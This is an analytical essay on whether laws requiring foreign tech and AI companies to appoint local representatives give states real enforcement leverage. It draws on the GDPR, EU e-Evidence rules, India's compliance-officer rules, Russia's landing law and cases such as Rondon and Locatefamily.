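# Whether local representative mandates give states real leverage over foreign AI developers

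## Why states ask foreign companies for a local representative

A local representative is a person or firm inside a country whom a foreign company must name to deal with that country's authorities. Some statutes use the term "authorised representative", "legal representative" or "domestic agent" instead. The requirement applies to companies that serve people in a country without having an office there, and the internet has made such companies very common.

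The European Union has done the most to spread local representative mandates. It included one in Article 27 of its data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. Under the EU's Data Act, foreign companies that sell internet-connected products in Europe had until 12 September 2025 to name a representative (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Saini's *Why the increase in business representatives in the EU* gives 18 August 2026 as the deadline under a further package, on electronic evidence for criminal cases. *Internet & Jurisdiction Global Status Report 2019*, by the law professor Dan Svantesson (2019), calls the trend "rep localization" and identifies it in China and in a Thai data protection bill that drew on Europe's. It also reports that South Korea was planning its own guidelines. The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act now extend the duty to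 foreign developers of artificial intelligence. It is harder to say whether the duty gives a government any hold over a company whose engineers, computers and money are all elsewhere.

### Why a fine stops at the border

Suppose a company in California runs a chatbot that many people in Argentina use, but has no office, staff or bank account there. The Argentine parliament can still pass a law that covers the chatbot, a power lawyers call jurisdiction to prescribe. Making the company obey takes jurisdiction to enforce, which is the power to search premises, seize money or arrest people, and that power mostly ends at the border.

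The classic authority is a 1927 ruling of the Permanent Court of International Justice, *The Case of the SS "Lotus"*, which arose when Turkey prosecuted a French ship's officer after a collision at sea. The court held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form" on another state's territory unless a custom or treaty permits it, but that a state may apply its law at home to events abroad. So Argentina may legislate about the Californian company and even try it in Buenos Aires, but it may not send anyone to California to collect a penalty.

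A state also may not inspect a company abroad without consent. Svantesson's *Extraterritoriality in the Context of Data Privacy Regulation* treats the power to investigate as a separate kind of jurisdiction, since privacy and consumer cases often depend on an agency's inquiries. It quotes Singapore's information ministry, which proposed a data law in 2012 that would cover companies abroad, but conceded that it would find it difficult to investigate a company with no presence in Singapore, let alone act against one. The ministry kept the provision as a deterrent and so that local and foreign companies would face the same rules. Some inspections abroad do take place with consent. Azzi's study of the GDPR's reach, *The Challenges Faced by the Extraterritorial Scope*, describes how a German data protection authority audited a Citibank subsidiary in the United States in 1996, after the bank had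 agreed. The privacy lawyer Christopher Kuner, whom Azzi cites, believes that the authority also had the American government's consent.

Suppose the Argentine regulator fines the company, the company ignores the fine, and the regulator asks a California court to collect it. The court will almost certainly refuse, because American courts do not enforce foreign tax and penal judgments. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign Judgments* traces this rule to long-standing common law. An Argentine business with an unpaid debt would have a much better chance of collecting. Thirty-eight US states and the District of Columbia have adopted one of two model laws under which courts presume that a foreign money judgment deserves recognition, but both laws exclude fines and penalties.

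Courts treat close allies the same way. Canada sued tobacco companies in an American court over taxes it said it had lost through their conduct. The judges in *Attorney General of Canada v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Holdings, Inc* rejected the claim under the "revenue rule", by which one country's courts do not enforce another's tax claims, and noted that Canada follows the rule too. The American Law Institute reports that a court in the Northern Mariana Islands, a US territory, similarly refused to recognise a South Korean criminal judgment in a civil case.

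The usual defence of these rules is that a court collecting another state's fines would be doing a foreign government's work, and that a court choosing between acceptable and unacceptable foreign penal laws might embarrass its own government. *Foreign Public Law and the Colour of Comity* (2023) argues instead that reciprocity is the only plausible justification, but points out that common law courts pay little attention to how the other country's courts would behave.

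There are ways around the rule. Some treaties on mutual legal assistance cover fines, and since 2000 the US Attorney General has been able to ask a federal court to enforce certain foreign forfeiture judgments. Both require the cooperation of the company's home government, which may be reluctant to help a foreign regulator punish one of its own firms.

Many legal proceedings cannot start until the company has been formally given the documents, a step called service of process. For civil and commercial cases between Argentina and the United States, the main channel is the Hague Service Convention of 1965, under which a central authority in the receiving country handles the request. If no proof of delivery comes back, the court must wait at least six months before going ahead. The convention may not cover a regulator's penalty notice. Skipping formal service is risky, because an American court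 can refuse to recognise the eventual judgment if the company lacked notice. When Svantesson surveyed experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, 68% disagreed that the existing tools of legal cooperation between states deal effectively with online abuses, and 2% agreed. Several complained that the procedures were too slow for the internet.

### Four duties that look alike

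Governments have tried several ways of closing this gap, and news reports tend not to distinguish between them. A demand that a company "be present" in a country can mean any of the following.

| Duty | What the company must do | What the authorities gain |
|---|---|---|
| Contact point | Publish an address, often just an e-mail address, that someone answers | Quicker replies, but nobody within their reach |
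| Local representative | Give a person or firm in the country a mandate to deal with the authorities | A place to deliver papers, and under some laws a party to pursue |
| Establishment | Open a real office or subsidiary of its own | Staff, premises and bank accounts that local courts can reach |
| Licence | Obtain permission before offering the service, and keep it | The power to end the service lawfully by withdrawing permission |

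The EU's Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms and other intermediaries, contains both of the lighter duties, a contact point and a legal representative. The contact point is for day-to-day messages and needs no physical location. The legal representative must be in the EU, and authorities may hold the representative liable for the foreign company's breaches.

Requiring a local establishment goes much further than requiring a representative. Vietnam's 2018 cybersecurity law requires platforms to run a local office, store data in the country and remove offending content within a day of a request. Offices matter because they expose the parent company to local law. In the Google Spain case, the EU's Court of Justice applied European data law to Google's American parent on the ground that its Spanish office made the search engine profitable. Enforcement is also not much of a problem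 where a company keeps assets in the EU, as Azzi points out, although a court may have to freeze the assets before the company moves them.

When a licence is required, a company has to satisfy the state before it can have any customers. Telephone companies operated this way for decades. Entreprenörskapsforum (2023), a Swedish research organisation, describes the move from licensed national telecoms to internet services outside local control as a shift of power. Requiring a local representative is a modest attempt to regain some of that power without licensing every website.

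Actual laws do not always separate local representatives cleanly from contact points or licences. In October 2018 India's Home Ministry told Facebook, Google and WhatsApp to appoint local grievance officers, who would ensure that objectionable content was removed. Such an officer is based in India, like a representative, but the job is closer to a contact point's. China requires a local representative as a condition of doing any business online, which makes the requirement similar to a licence.

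### What a representative could add

Having a company's representative in Buenos Aires helps the Argentine regulator in some ways, most obviously in delivering legal papers. The regulator can serve them within the city without going through a foreign authority, and the company will struggle to argue later that it never heard about the case.

A representative may also be a source of documents. The GDPR requires representatives to cooperate with the authorities, and the EU's electronic evidence rules provide for a legal representative specifically for gathering evidence in criminal proceedings. But a representative can hand over only what it holds or what its client sends. If the server logs are in California and the client does not want to send them, having a representative does not help the regulator get them.

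A local representative may also give the state someone to collect from if the company cannot or will not pay. Azzi doubts how far this can go. Companies may struggle to find anyone willing to take on a potentially enormous liability for a client, and whoever accepts may have little influence over the client and too little money to cover the penalty. Svantesson has the opposite worry, that the value of the whole system is in question unless the authorities can hold the representative fully accountable. Both points seem right, so lawmakers face a dilemma, because the liability that would make a representative worth pursuing also makes the job hard to fill.

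The remaining benefit arises when a company names nobody. A regulator can establish that a foreign company has no representative by spending a few minutes with its privacy notice, whereas proving that it mishandles data takes an investigation, and investigations abroad need consent. Bell, in *GDPR EU representative enforcement continues*, calls the omission an apparent and immediate failure that regulators can use to push a company into engaging with them. Bell runs DataRep, a firm that sells representation, and so has an interest in regulators taking the duty seriously. The argument is sound but limited, because the penalty for having no representative is another fine on a company outside the regulator's territory. When Europe's data protection authorities finalised their guidance on the GDPR's territorial reach, Adams and Reese's *GDPR Guidelines Finalized, but How Will They Be Enforced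 for Non-EU Companies?* noted that it was still unclear how the authorities would enforce the law against a foreign company that had appointed nobody.

Even for a large market, the requirement has gaps, and it becomes less practical as more countries adopt it. A company needs only one representative for the whole EU, which Svantesson thinks many will accept. He asks whether they would also find it worthwhile to keep one in Afghanistan, Argentina and Australia, and concludes that the approach is not a solution for most countries.

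### Leverage, and where it might come from

A company can fully comply with a mandate, for example by hiring a firm in Dublin to forward its mail, without changing its product or anything else it does. Appointing a representative is therefore poor evidence of state power. From here on, "leverage" means a host state's ability to make a foreign company do something it would not otherwise have done. The host state is the one where people use the service.

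It is hard to measure whether a legal claim changes what companies would otherwise have done. In *European Union Claims of Jurisdiction over the Internet*, Svantesson writes that the biggest companies adjusted to the GDPR, but he thinks they would have done so under a much more modest claim of jurisdiction. He expected many smaller foreign businesses to carry on as before and hope to avoid enforcement, which was reasonable because European regulators lack the resources to pursue them all. Others blocked European users, as the *Chicago Tribune* did with its website, which was a change in conduct but not the one the EU wanted.

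Svantesson distinguishes "bark jurisdiction", a claim that a law applies to someone without any realistic means of making that person comply, from "bite jurisdiction", which includes the means. Bark jurisdiction can have some value, as the Singaporean ministry hoped, because some companies obey laws that nobody can enforce against them. Azzi applies the terms to the GDPR and finds that representatives will probably help in some cases, but that more reliable pressure comes indirectly, from companies' fear for their reputations and from the rules on sending data out of Europe.

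In their 2006 book *Who Controls the Internet?*, the American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu gave an influential account of how states can enforce their rules on foreign internet services when their officers cannot cross the border. *Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, Who Controls the Internet?*, a review by Movius (2007), summarises their main argument as being that national governments still regulate the internet by coercing and controlling local intermediaries. These are businesses that stand between a foreign service and its users, such as network operators, search engines and banks. The state puts pressure on them instead of the foreign company because they are within its reach.

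*The Middle Lane on the Information Superhighway* recounts a French lawsuit over Nazi memorabilia on Yahoo's auction pages. Yahoo at first ignored the suit and said it could not know where its visitors were. But it also had a subsidiary in France, which the plaintiffs had sued too. In 2000 the French court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from the material, and early in 2001 Yahoo banned most such items from its auctions. Yahoo maintained that the French orders had nothing to do with the ban. That may be true, and the case shows how hard it is to prove leverage even when the sequence of events makes it look obvious.

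Goldsmith and Wu list local intermediaries, local assets and local persons as targets a government can reach within its own territory. A representative mandate is meant to create a local person where a foreign company has none. But a hired representative is a weak substitute for an intermediary because no traffic or revenue passes through it. If a state puts pressure on the representative, the company loses a contractor, not the users it would lose if the state put pressure on an app store.

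Svantesson accepts most of this, but he would strike the word "only" from Goldsmith and Wu's claim that governments can use their coercive powers "only" within their borders, because power at home can do a great deal of damage to a company abroad. Through what he calls "market destroying measures", a court could forbid the foreign company to trade in the country, declare that nobody there has to pay the debts they owe it, or forbid residents to do business with it. He compares this to Hugo Grotius's seventeenth-century argument that a state can hold sovereignty over coastal waters because it can constrain passing ships from the land. By the same reasoning, a state has "market sovereignty" over online conduct if it can effectively close the market that the conduct serves. *The extraterritoriality of EU data privacy law* proposes this as a test of how far a state's legal claims should reach.

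Svantesson also thinks this is the gentler way to enforce the law. The company loses one market but keeps the rest of its business, and if states agreed to go no further, chief executives would no longer have to fear arrest when they travel. But the threat is only as strong as the company's interest in the market. A company facing heavy fines in a country where it earns little may leave, and Svantesson accepts that this puts small countries at a disadvantage.

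When a foreign company gives in to a state, it is hard to tell whether the cause was its local representative or the prospect of losing the market, because states usually combine the two. A state demands a representative and threatens to restrict the service if none is appointed, and the company appoints one. If representatives themselves make a difference, companies that appoint them should behave differently afterwards, even in countries that have never threatened to block a service. If the threat is what matters, appointments should follow threats, states with large markets should gain far more from the requirement than states with small ones, and a representative appointed without a threat should change very little.

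## What the representative is liable for

A representative is more useful to a regulator if it has to answer for what its client does, and laws differ widely on whether it must. The GDPR makes a representative responsible for little beyond its own paperwork, while under India's social media rules a named employee can face criminal proceedings over what users post.

### The GDPR and the Rondon case

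Article 27 of the GDPR requires a foreign company to give its representative a mandate "to be addressed in addition to or instead of" the company on all issues related to its processing of personal data. Under the article, naming a representative does not prevent legal action against the company itself. The article does not specify whether the representative can face penalties for the company's breaches.

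The doubt about the representative's liability comes from Recital 80. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the articles but which create no duties of their own. *Article 27 representatives are not liable for the acts of controllers*, a case note from the London barristers' chambers 5 Essex, quotes the recital as saying that the representative "should be subject to enforcement proceedings" if the company does not comply. Taken alone, that seems to permit fining the representative.

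The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues joint guidance for Europe's data protection authorities, seems to have changed its position on enforcement against representatives. Its draft guidance treated them as possible targets. The final version, *Guidelines 3/2018* (2019), refers instead to starting enforcement "through" the representative, and Mondaq's *EDPB adopts final version of guidelines on the territorial scope* takes the change to mean that the representative is only a conduit to the company. The EDPB now holds that the GDPR creates no "substitutive liability", so a regulator cannot make the representative pay in the company's place. It can hold the representative directly liable only for the duties to keep a record of the company's data processing (Article 30) and to supply information the regulator orders (Article 58(1)(a)).

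The company still owes any fine imposed on it, even though one passage in the guidelines allows authorities to "address" that fine to the representative. This most likely means that the authority may deliver the penalty notice to the representative, which is useful because formal delivery abroad can be slow.

The representative can also have only a slight connection to the company. A law firm or consultancy can represent many clients at once under service contracts. The company does not have to notify any authority of the appointment, as long as it tells users who the representative is, for example in its privacy notice. The representative takes the company's instructions, so the EDPB thinks it cannot also be the company's data protection officer, a post that requires independence. Having a representative does not count as having an establishment in the EU, so a regulator cannot reach the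 parent company by treating the appointment as a local office.

An Austrian court had a chance to rule on a representative's liability in March 2019, after an American company with a Dutch representative sent a marketing e-mail to someone in Austria without consent. According to DataRep's *First discussion of the EU Representative in court* (2019), the court relied on the rule that appointing a representative does not prevent legal action against the company itself, so it did not have to decide when a representative becomes liable.

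The High Court of England and Wales did decide this question in *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions* (2021). Rondon, a businessman living in Italy, objected to his profile in a database that helps businesses comply with laws against money laundering and terrorism financing. The database belonged to an American company, World Compliance Inc. Rondon sued the company's representative, LexisNexis Risk Solutions UK, and asked the court to make it erase his data, notify everyone who had received the data, and compensate him.

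*Case comment* (2021), by the London law firm Bindmans, sets out the two readings of Article 27 that the court had to choose between. Rondon's lawyers argued that a representative is the local embodiment of the foreign company and is liable alongside it. LexisNexis argued that "to be addressed" means only that people may contact the representative.

Mrs Justice Collins Rice rejected the claim. She accepted that a representative has a "considerably fuller role than a mere postbox", because it must inform the public and cooperate with regulators. But making it liable for everything its client does would be a far more ambitious policy, and she thought lawmakers who wanted that would have put it in an article rather than one sentence of a recital, particularly when Article 27 separately provides for suing the company.

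She also saw a practical problem, which is that anyone a court orders to erase data must be able to erase it. The GDPR gives this responsibility to the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The representative has no such authority, and the GDPR does not appear to assume that it has a contractual right to compel its client. According to Pinsent Masons' report of her reasoning, enforcing against the representative as if it were the controller would imply that it had such powers.

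Her reading of the text is convincing, but it leaves people in Rondon's position with a poor remedy. Rondon sued a substantial business in the same corporate group as the database's owner, and he still lost. A small firm that forwards letters would be an even less promising target. Claimants now need the court's permission to serve papers on the company abroad, which adds cost and delay. The judge gave Rondon permission to appeal, but Global Data Review's *LexisNexis article 27 liability case settles* reports that the parties settled before the January hearing. The ruling does not bind courts in the EU, though they would be interpreting the same words. Article 54 of the EU's AI Act, on foreign providers of general-purpose AI models, also uses the phrase "in addition to or instead of".

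### Shared liability in newer EU laws

The Digital Services Act addresses the representative's liability in an article, while the GDPR left it to a recital. The liability clause in Article 13, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, begins, "It shall be possible for the designated legal representative to be held liable". This is in addition to the platform's own liability. The platform must also give the representative enough powers and resources to cooperate with the authorities and comply with their decisions, and send the representative's contact details to the national regulator.

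The member state where the representative resides has the main responsibility for enforcement, and fines for breaches can reach 6% of annual worldwide turnover, as Taylor Wessing explain. For a platform with €1 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €60 million, far more than a firm selling representation is likely to have. The clause allows the representative to be held liable, but it does not specify when a regulator should pursue the representative instead of the platform, or whether the representative has a defence if the platform withheld information from it.

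The e-Evidence Directive (2023/1544; European Parliament and Council, 2023) went further, though for a narrower purpose. A judge in Lyon who wanted an American e-mail provider's records for a fraud investigation would traditionally send a request to the US government. Under the new rules, the judge can send a binding order straight to the provider's representative in, say, Dublin. *EU e-Evidence* (Judge-Raza, 2026) gives the deadline for producing the data as ten days, or eight hours if there is an imminent threat to someone's life or safety or to critical infrastructure. If the provider still refuses after the enforcement process is complete, the Irish authorities can penalise it, and the maximum fine must be at least 2% of its worldwide annual turnover.

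The directive makes the representative responsible for "receipt of, compliance with and enforcement of" such orders. It also makes the representative and the company jointly and severally liable, so each is "subject to penalties for non-compliance by any of them". Such liability normally lets an authority pursue either party for the full amount and leave the two to settle who bears it.

Collins Rice's practical objection has much less force here. Companies must give their representatives the powers and resources to comply, and member states must verify that they have done so. Recital 16 rules out the excuse that a representative is not "empowered to deliver data". The company and the representative also cannot blame poor communication between them. Whether a representative is weak therefore depends partly on lawmakers, who can require the company to give it real authority.

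The liability is still limited in several ways:

- It covers orders for evidence in criminal proceedings. A representative does not become answerable for whether its client's product is safe or lawful.
- Joint liability does not apply to conduct that is a criminal offence in the member state imposing the penalty, so the representative does not take on its client's crimes.
- Penalties may "under no circumstances" result in a ban on the service, even a temporary one. That removes the threat of losing the market, which may be the main reason that foreign companies give in to states.
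- The directive leaves the parties free to agree who ultimately pays a penalty, so a representative can ask its client to reimburse it.

American law also still applies when a representative in Dublin receives an order. Judge-Raza warns that handing over the content of messages may breach the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers can disclose. A separate EU regulation governing the orders includes a procedure for objecting on such grounds. If the objection fails, the company may be unable to comply with both countries' laws.

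The directive may not apply to AI companies. It covers services through which users communicate with each other, and services that store or process users' data if storage is a defining part of the service. A chatbot user communicates only with the provider's system. A chatbot that keeps long conversation histories and uploaded files might qualify under the storage test, but one that keeps nothing probably would not.

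Member states have been slow to put the directive into effect. Unlike an EU regulation, a directive has to be written into each country's own law, a process called transposition. The deadline for this one was 18 February 2026. In March the European Commission opened proceedings against 22 of the 27 member states for failing to report full transposition. Its *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives* lists Ireland, France, Spain and the Netherlands among the 22. Only Croatia, Denmark, Germany, Italy and Slovakia are not on the list.

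Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, confirms that the accompanying regulation has applied since August 2026. Portugal published its transposing law on 20 August. According to The Portugal Brief's *A New Law Lets Judicial Authorities Anywhere in the EU Demand Data* (2026), providers there have six months, until February 2027, to appoint a representative.

The delay matters because a directive cannot by itself impose duties on private companies. Where a country has not passed a law to implement it, authorities have a weak basis for penalising a representative under the joint liability clause. Companies may also appoint their representative in any country where they offer services, so a reluctant company has some reason to choose one that is slow to implement the directive. Judge-Raza reports that the Commission accepts that countries are at different stages, and advises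 providers to be ready anyway. It is too early to know whether authorities will fine representatives.

### India's resident compliance officer

The European laws put money at risk, and India's Information Technology Rules of February 2021 also put a particular employee at risk. The rules impose extra duties on social media services with more than five million registered users in India. They gave those services three months to appoint three people living in the country: a chief compliance officer, a police contact available at all hours, and a grievance officer for users' complaints.

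The compliance officer bears the legal risk. Under Rule 4, an officer who fails to ensure that the company observes due diligence "shall be liable in any proceedings relating to any relevant third-party information" that the service hosts, including users' posts. The officer must also be a senior employee, so a company can't hire a law firm to take the risk.

The criminal exposure comes mainly from the Information Technology Act, the statute behind the rules. A service that disobeys a government order to block content commits an offence that carries up to seven years in prison. When a company commits an offence under the Act, the people in charge of its business are also guilty, unless they show that they did not know of it or that they exercised due diligence. Prosecutors can easily identify a resident compliance officer.

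Section 79 of the Act gives companies that run online services immunity for what their users post, much as American law does. Under Rule 7, a company that does not follow the rules also loses that immunity.

Twitter tested this in 2021. Facebook, Google and WhatsApp named officers around the deadline in late May, while Twitter asked for more time. The government sent Twitter a "final notice" in early June, and in July it told the Delhi High Court that Twitter had failed to comply and had lost its immunity. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, argued that only a court could decide whether Twitter had lost immunity, and only in a case about particular content. But even a disputed loss of immunity was a serious problem for Twitter, whose users in India post constantly, and police in several states had begun naming the company in complaints about posts.

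Twitter first tried to fill the compliance job with a contractor. At the end of July the judge objected that the rules required an employee and gave the company a final chance to comply. In August Twitter appointed permanent staff to all three posts, and the government told the court that the company now complied.

This is fairly good evidence of leverage over the appointment itself. Twitter had resisted, the government threatened something Twitter valued, and Twitter gave in about ten weeks after the deadline. The officer's legal exposure still mattered afterwards. In June 2022 the ministry warned Twitter of criminal proceedings if it did not carry out outstanding blocking orders. Reuters reported that Twitter complied and then challenged some of the orders in court.

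India could threaten Twitter's staff without the new rules, however. Three weeks before issuing them, during large protests by farmers, the government raised the prospect of prison after Twitter restored accounts it had been ordered to block. In June 2021, police in Uttar Pradesh summoned Manish Maheshwari, who ran Twitter's Indian business, because users had shared a video of an assault. He was not the compliance officer and said he had no control over content. The Karnataka High Court protected him from arrest and later set the summons aside. The rules made such pressure more reliable because they required the company to always have somebody senior in the country.

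### Russia's landing law

Russia's July 2021 law on foreign companies' internet activities, usually called the "landing law", required an actual establishment. It applied to foreign websites and apps with more than 500,000 daily users in Russia. Their owners had to register with the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, and put a complaints form on their sites. From 1 January 2022 they also needed a branch, office or subsidiary in Russia that could represent them in court and carry out official demands to restrict content. Penalties for refusing escalated from public warnings and advertising bans to blocking.

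In November 2021 Roskomnadzor published a list of thirteen companies, including Google, Apple, Meta, Twitter, TikTok, Telegram and Spotify. By February 2022 only a few, including Apple and Spotify, had taken the steps to open the required entity. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Spotify closed its new office within weeks, and the Russian government blocked Facebook and Twitter. The law had operated for less than two months before the invasion, so it is hard to tell how many more companies would have complied.

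The best-known example of Russian pressure came before the office requirement took effect. The team of Alexei Navalny, an opposition politician then in prison, ran an app that recommended the candidate in each district with the best chance of beating the ruling party. Roskomnadzor demanded the app's removal in August 2021, but Apple and Google kept it in their stores. On 17 September, the first day of voting in the parliamentary election, both removed it in Russia.

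In March 2022, Greg Miller and Joseph Menn reported in *The Washington Post* that agents had gone to the home of Google's most senior executive in Moscow and told her she had 24 hours to get the app taken down or she would go to prison. Google moved her to a hotel under a false name, but the agents found her there too. Apple's main representative in the city had a similar experience, and the app was gone within hours.

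The state had clear leverage in this case. Both companies had refused for weeks, then complied on the day it mattered most. But the case provides limited support for representative mandates, because the pressure worked through executives the companies already employed in Moscow. A law firm on a service contract has no control over an app store, and Google probably would not have acted as quickly to protect a contractor.

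Google's Russian subsidiary also had assets that the state could seize. In December 2021 a Moscow court fined Google 7.2 billion roubles, then about $98 million, for repeatedly failing to delete banned content. The court based the fine on Google's revenue in Russia. Bailiffs seized the subsidiary's bank accounts in the following months, and in May 2022 Google said the seizure had left the subsidiary unable to pay its staff and suppliers. The subsidiary filed for bankruptcy in June, and a court declared it bankrupt in October 2023.

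Russia collected some money this way, but it lost the office it could put pressure on, while Google continued to offer its search engine and YouTube from abroad. In a dispute over Russian television channels that YouTube had blocked, daily penalties had added up to about two undecillion roubles (a two followed by 36 zeros) by October 2024.

### Who would take the job?

Liability makes representatives hard to find, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a firm in Dublin is considering a client with a turnover of €1 billion, under a law that allows fines of up to 2% of turnover, or €20 million. If the firm thinks there is a one in a thousand chance each year that it will have to pay the largest fine itself, it needs to charge €20,000 a year for that risk alone. Under the GDPR the equivalent charge is close to zero, since the firm is liable only for its own records and replies. Mondaq's commentary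 likewise suggests that the EDPB's narrow reading encourages firms to offer representation and so makes it easier for foreign companies to find someone.

A representative can ask its client for an indemnity, a promise to repay any penalty. Bindmans expected representatives to keep asking for indemnities even after the Rondon ruling had reduced their risk. But the authorities are most likely to pursue a representative when the client has stopped cooperating, which is also when the client is least likely to honor the indemnity.

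A company with €50,000 in the bank can lose only €50,000, whatever the size of the fine, so heavy liability deters it less than it would a large law firm. The economist Steven Shavell described this in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem", in which people who cannot pay for the harm they cause have too little reason to prevent it. If a law raises the fines without requiring representatives to hold capital or insurance, careful firms may leave the market to firms with few assets. The e-Evidence Directive requires companies to give representatives the resources to comply with orders, but a representative with those resources may still be unable to pay a fine.

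Criminal liability avoids this problem, because even someone with no money can go to prison, and no client can serve the sentence for them. It also gives a company its strongest reason to keep its people out of the country. Twitter moved Maheshwari to a job in the United States in August 2021, though it did not link the move to the police case. X, formerly Twitter, closed its Brazilian office in 2024 after saying that a judge had threatened its representative with arrest. This would be a bigger problem for a small market than for India, because a company with few users in a country has little reason to expose anyone to prosecution there.

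Critics call the laws that put individuals at risk "hostage-taking laws". They argue that the state targets the local employee because her employer will give up a great deal to keep her out of prison, regardless of what she has done or can do. The threat works whether or not the order is lawful. A company would normally contest a dubious order to remove content in court, which takes months, but it cannot easily do that while agents are waiting outside a colleague's hotel room. On this view, the main victims are the users whose speech is removed, and they have no part in the negotiation.

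Governments reply that they have no other effective way to enforce their laws against these companies. India's ministers argued that services with hundreds of millions of Indian users must obey Indian law, and that ordinary users need somebody in the country to complain to. Supporters of the Russian law said foreign platforms made money from Russians while ignoring Russian regulators. The EU makes a milder version of this argument in the first recital of the e-Evidence Directive, which says authorities "face difficulties with serving, ensuring compliance with and enforcing their decisions" when a service operates from outside their territory.

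The reply is correct about fines, which governments mostly cannot collect abroad. It is much less persuasive as a defence of threatening employees in the Indian and Russian cases. Google had a subsidiary with money in Russia, Twitter had a business in India, and both governments could block services and had done so. The threats got orders obeyed faster, and before anyone could test them in court.

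The charge of hostage-taking also does not fit every law that makes a representative liable. A Dublin firm that signs an e-Evidence mandate knows the risk, sets its own price and stands to lose money. India's rules give the compliance officer some protection on paper, since the officer is liable only for failing to ensure due diligence. How well this protects the officer depends on whether a court will hear the defence before the police act. Maheshwari found such a court in Karnataka, but Google's executive in Moscow was given 24 hours to comply.

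## How often companies appoint one under European law, and what fines achieve

Nobody knows how many foreign companies have appointed a representative under the GDPR, because companies do not have to report the appointment to any authority and no register exists. Neither the EDPB nor any national regulator seems to have published a count. The best available estimate, from DataRep, a company that sells representation, is that fewer than one in ten of the American companies that needed a representative in 2020 had one.

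### A survey by an interested firm

DataRep's *Privacy* (2020) checked the websites of 384 companies in Privacy Shield, a scheme in which American businesses certified that they protected personal data sent from Europe. (The EU's Court of Justice struck the scheme down that July.) The report found that 134 of the companies had an office in the EU and so needed no representative. Of the other 250, 19 (7.6%) had appointed one. The report's summary gives 6.6%, which looks like an error. If the sample was random, sampling error alone puts the true rate between about 4% and 11%.

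DataRep has a commercial interest in reporting a low number, because every company without a representative is a possible customer. It also did not name the companies, so others cannot repeat the count. Still, checking whether a privacy notice names a representative takes little judgement.

The assumption that all 250 companies needed a representative is more doubtful. According to Hunton, Article 27 exempts a company if its processing is occasional, involves no sensitive data on a large scale and is unlikely to put people at risk. Some participants may also have fallen outside the duty altogether, such as an American contractor that stores files for a German manufacturer but neither sells to people in Europe nor monitors them. The compliance rate among companies that had the duty could therefore be higher than 7.6%. However, these companies had all joined a European privacy scheme, and foreign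 companies in general are probably less careful.

DataRep thinks most of the companies did not know about the duty. It points out that 96.4% of the sample had an easy-to-find privacy notice, which Privacy Shield required, while the scheme's paperwork never mentioned representatives. Ignorance probably explains a lot. But American authorities could also act against a company that broke its Privacy Shield promises, and they had no reason to enforce Article 27. The figures would therefore look the same if companies knew both rules and followed the one that American authorities could enforce.

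Some of the appointments were also of limited use to the public. Only 15 of the 250 companies gave an EU address in their privacy notice, so at least four of the 19 with a representative did not tell users where in Europe to write.

DataRep did its survey before the best-known fine for a missing representative, and nobody seems to have repeated the survey since. Bell reports in *Awareness of the legal duty to appoint a GDPR Representative increases* that companies became more aware of the duty after regulators began to fine companies for breaching it, but greater awareness does not necessarily mean that more companies appointed a representative.

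### Locatefamily.com

In May 2021 the Dutch Data Protection Authority announced a fine of €525,000 against Locatefamily.com, a website that claims to help people find lost relatives. According to its announcement, *Fine of 525,000 euros for Locatefamily.com* (2021), the site published people's addresses and phone numbers, often without their knowledge, and those people struggled to have the details removed. The site claimed to list 350 million people, according to DataRep's *LocateFamily.com fined €525,000*.

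The regulator fined the site only for having no representative in the EU. GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines, lists Article 27 as the only provision cited, although people had also complained that the site ignored requests to erase their data. The regulator ordered the site to appoint a representative by 18 March 2021 or pay a further €20,000 every two weeks, up to €120,000. National Law Review calculated that the original fine and these penalties could total €645,000, and found no sign on the website that the site had appointed anyone.

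The regulator does not seem to have collected any of the fine. In November 2023, two and a half years after announcing it, the regulator was still asking the EDPB's outside expert what legal options it had for collecting it. It may not know whom to collect from. GRC World Forums places the company in the United States, while *Commentary on Dutch DPA's first fine for not appointing an EU representative*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), refers to a Canadian website.

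However, GRC World Forums report that Locatefamily did remove people's data in most cases when the regulator itself asked. The regulator apparently achieved more by writing to the site than by fining it, even though the site had no representative.

A company may reasonably decide not to appoint a representative, because the fee may be higher than the fine it expects to pay. If it estimates a one in 5,000 chance each year of a €525,000 fine, the expected cost is €105 a year. That cost is close to zero if the company has no assets in Europe and does not intend to pay.

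### Taking the fine to California, London and Beijing

The Dutch regulator sent its questions to an expert, Helena Kastlová. Her *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR* (2024) used Locatefamily as a test case and assumed that the company was American. The rule that American courts do not collect foreign penalties would alone defeat the claim, but the report shows that the regulator would face problems well before a judge applied it.

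If the regulator wanted to investigate the company in California first, it would need American consent. It could ask for help from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, with which it signed a memorandum of understanding in 2019. But the FTC's help is voluntary and covers only conduct that both countries prohibit. No American law requires companies to appoint a representative in Europe, so the FTC would have no violation to investigate.

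If the regulator skips the investigation and goes to court, it has only an agency's decision instead of a judgment, and international law does not oblige states to recognise each other's administrative decisions. A court may still enforce one. In 1962 a New York court enforced a German tribunal's order that a man repay an award of money, even though the tribunal was an administrative body, because he could have contested the order in court. Kastlová thinks American courts would probably apply the same rules to a final decision by a data protection authority as to a foreign judgment.

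The court would then ask whether the Netherlands had jurisdiction over Locatefamily. American due process requires "minimum contacts" between a defendant and the state claiming jurisdiction. The company's only connection with the Netherlands was presumably that it had collected data about Dutch people from the internet, and Kastlová finds it highly questionable that this would be enough.

Finally, the court would look at the purpose of the fine. Since *Huntington v. Attrill* in 1892, American courts have asked whether a judgment punishes a wrong against the public or compensates someone who suffered harm, regardless of whether the foreign law is labeled civil or criminal. The Dutch fine goes to the state and compensates nobody, so it counts as a penalty. In a similar dispute in 2006, over Nazi memorabilia on Yahoo, judges on the federal appeals court that covers California thought it "exceedingly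 unlikely" that any American court would enforce the daily penalties a French court had threatened.

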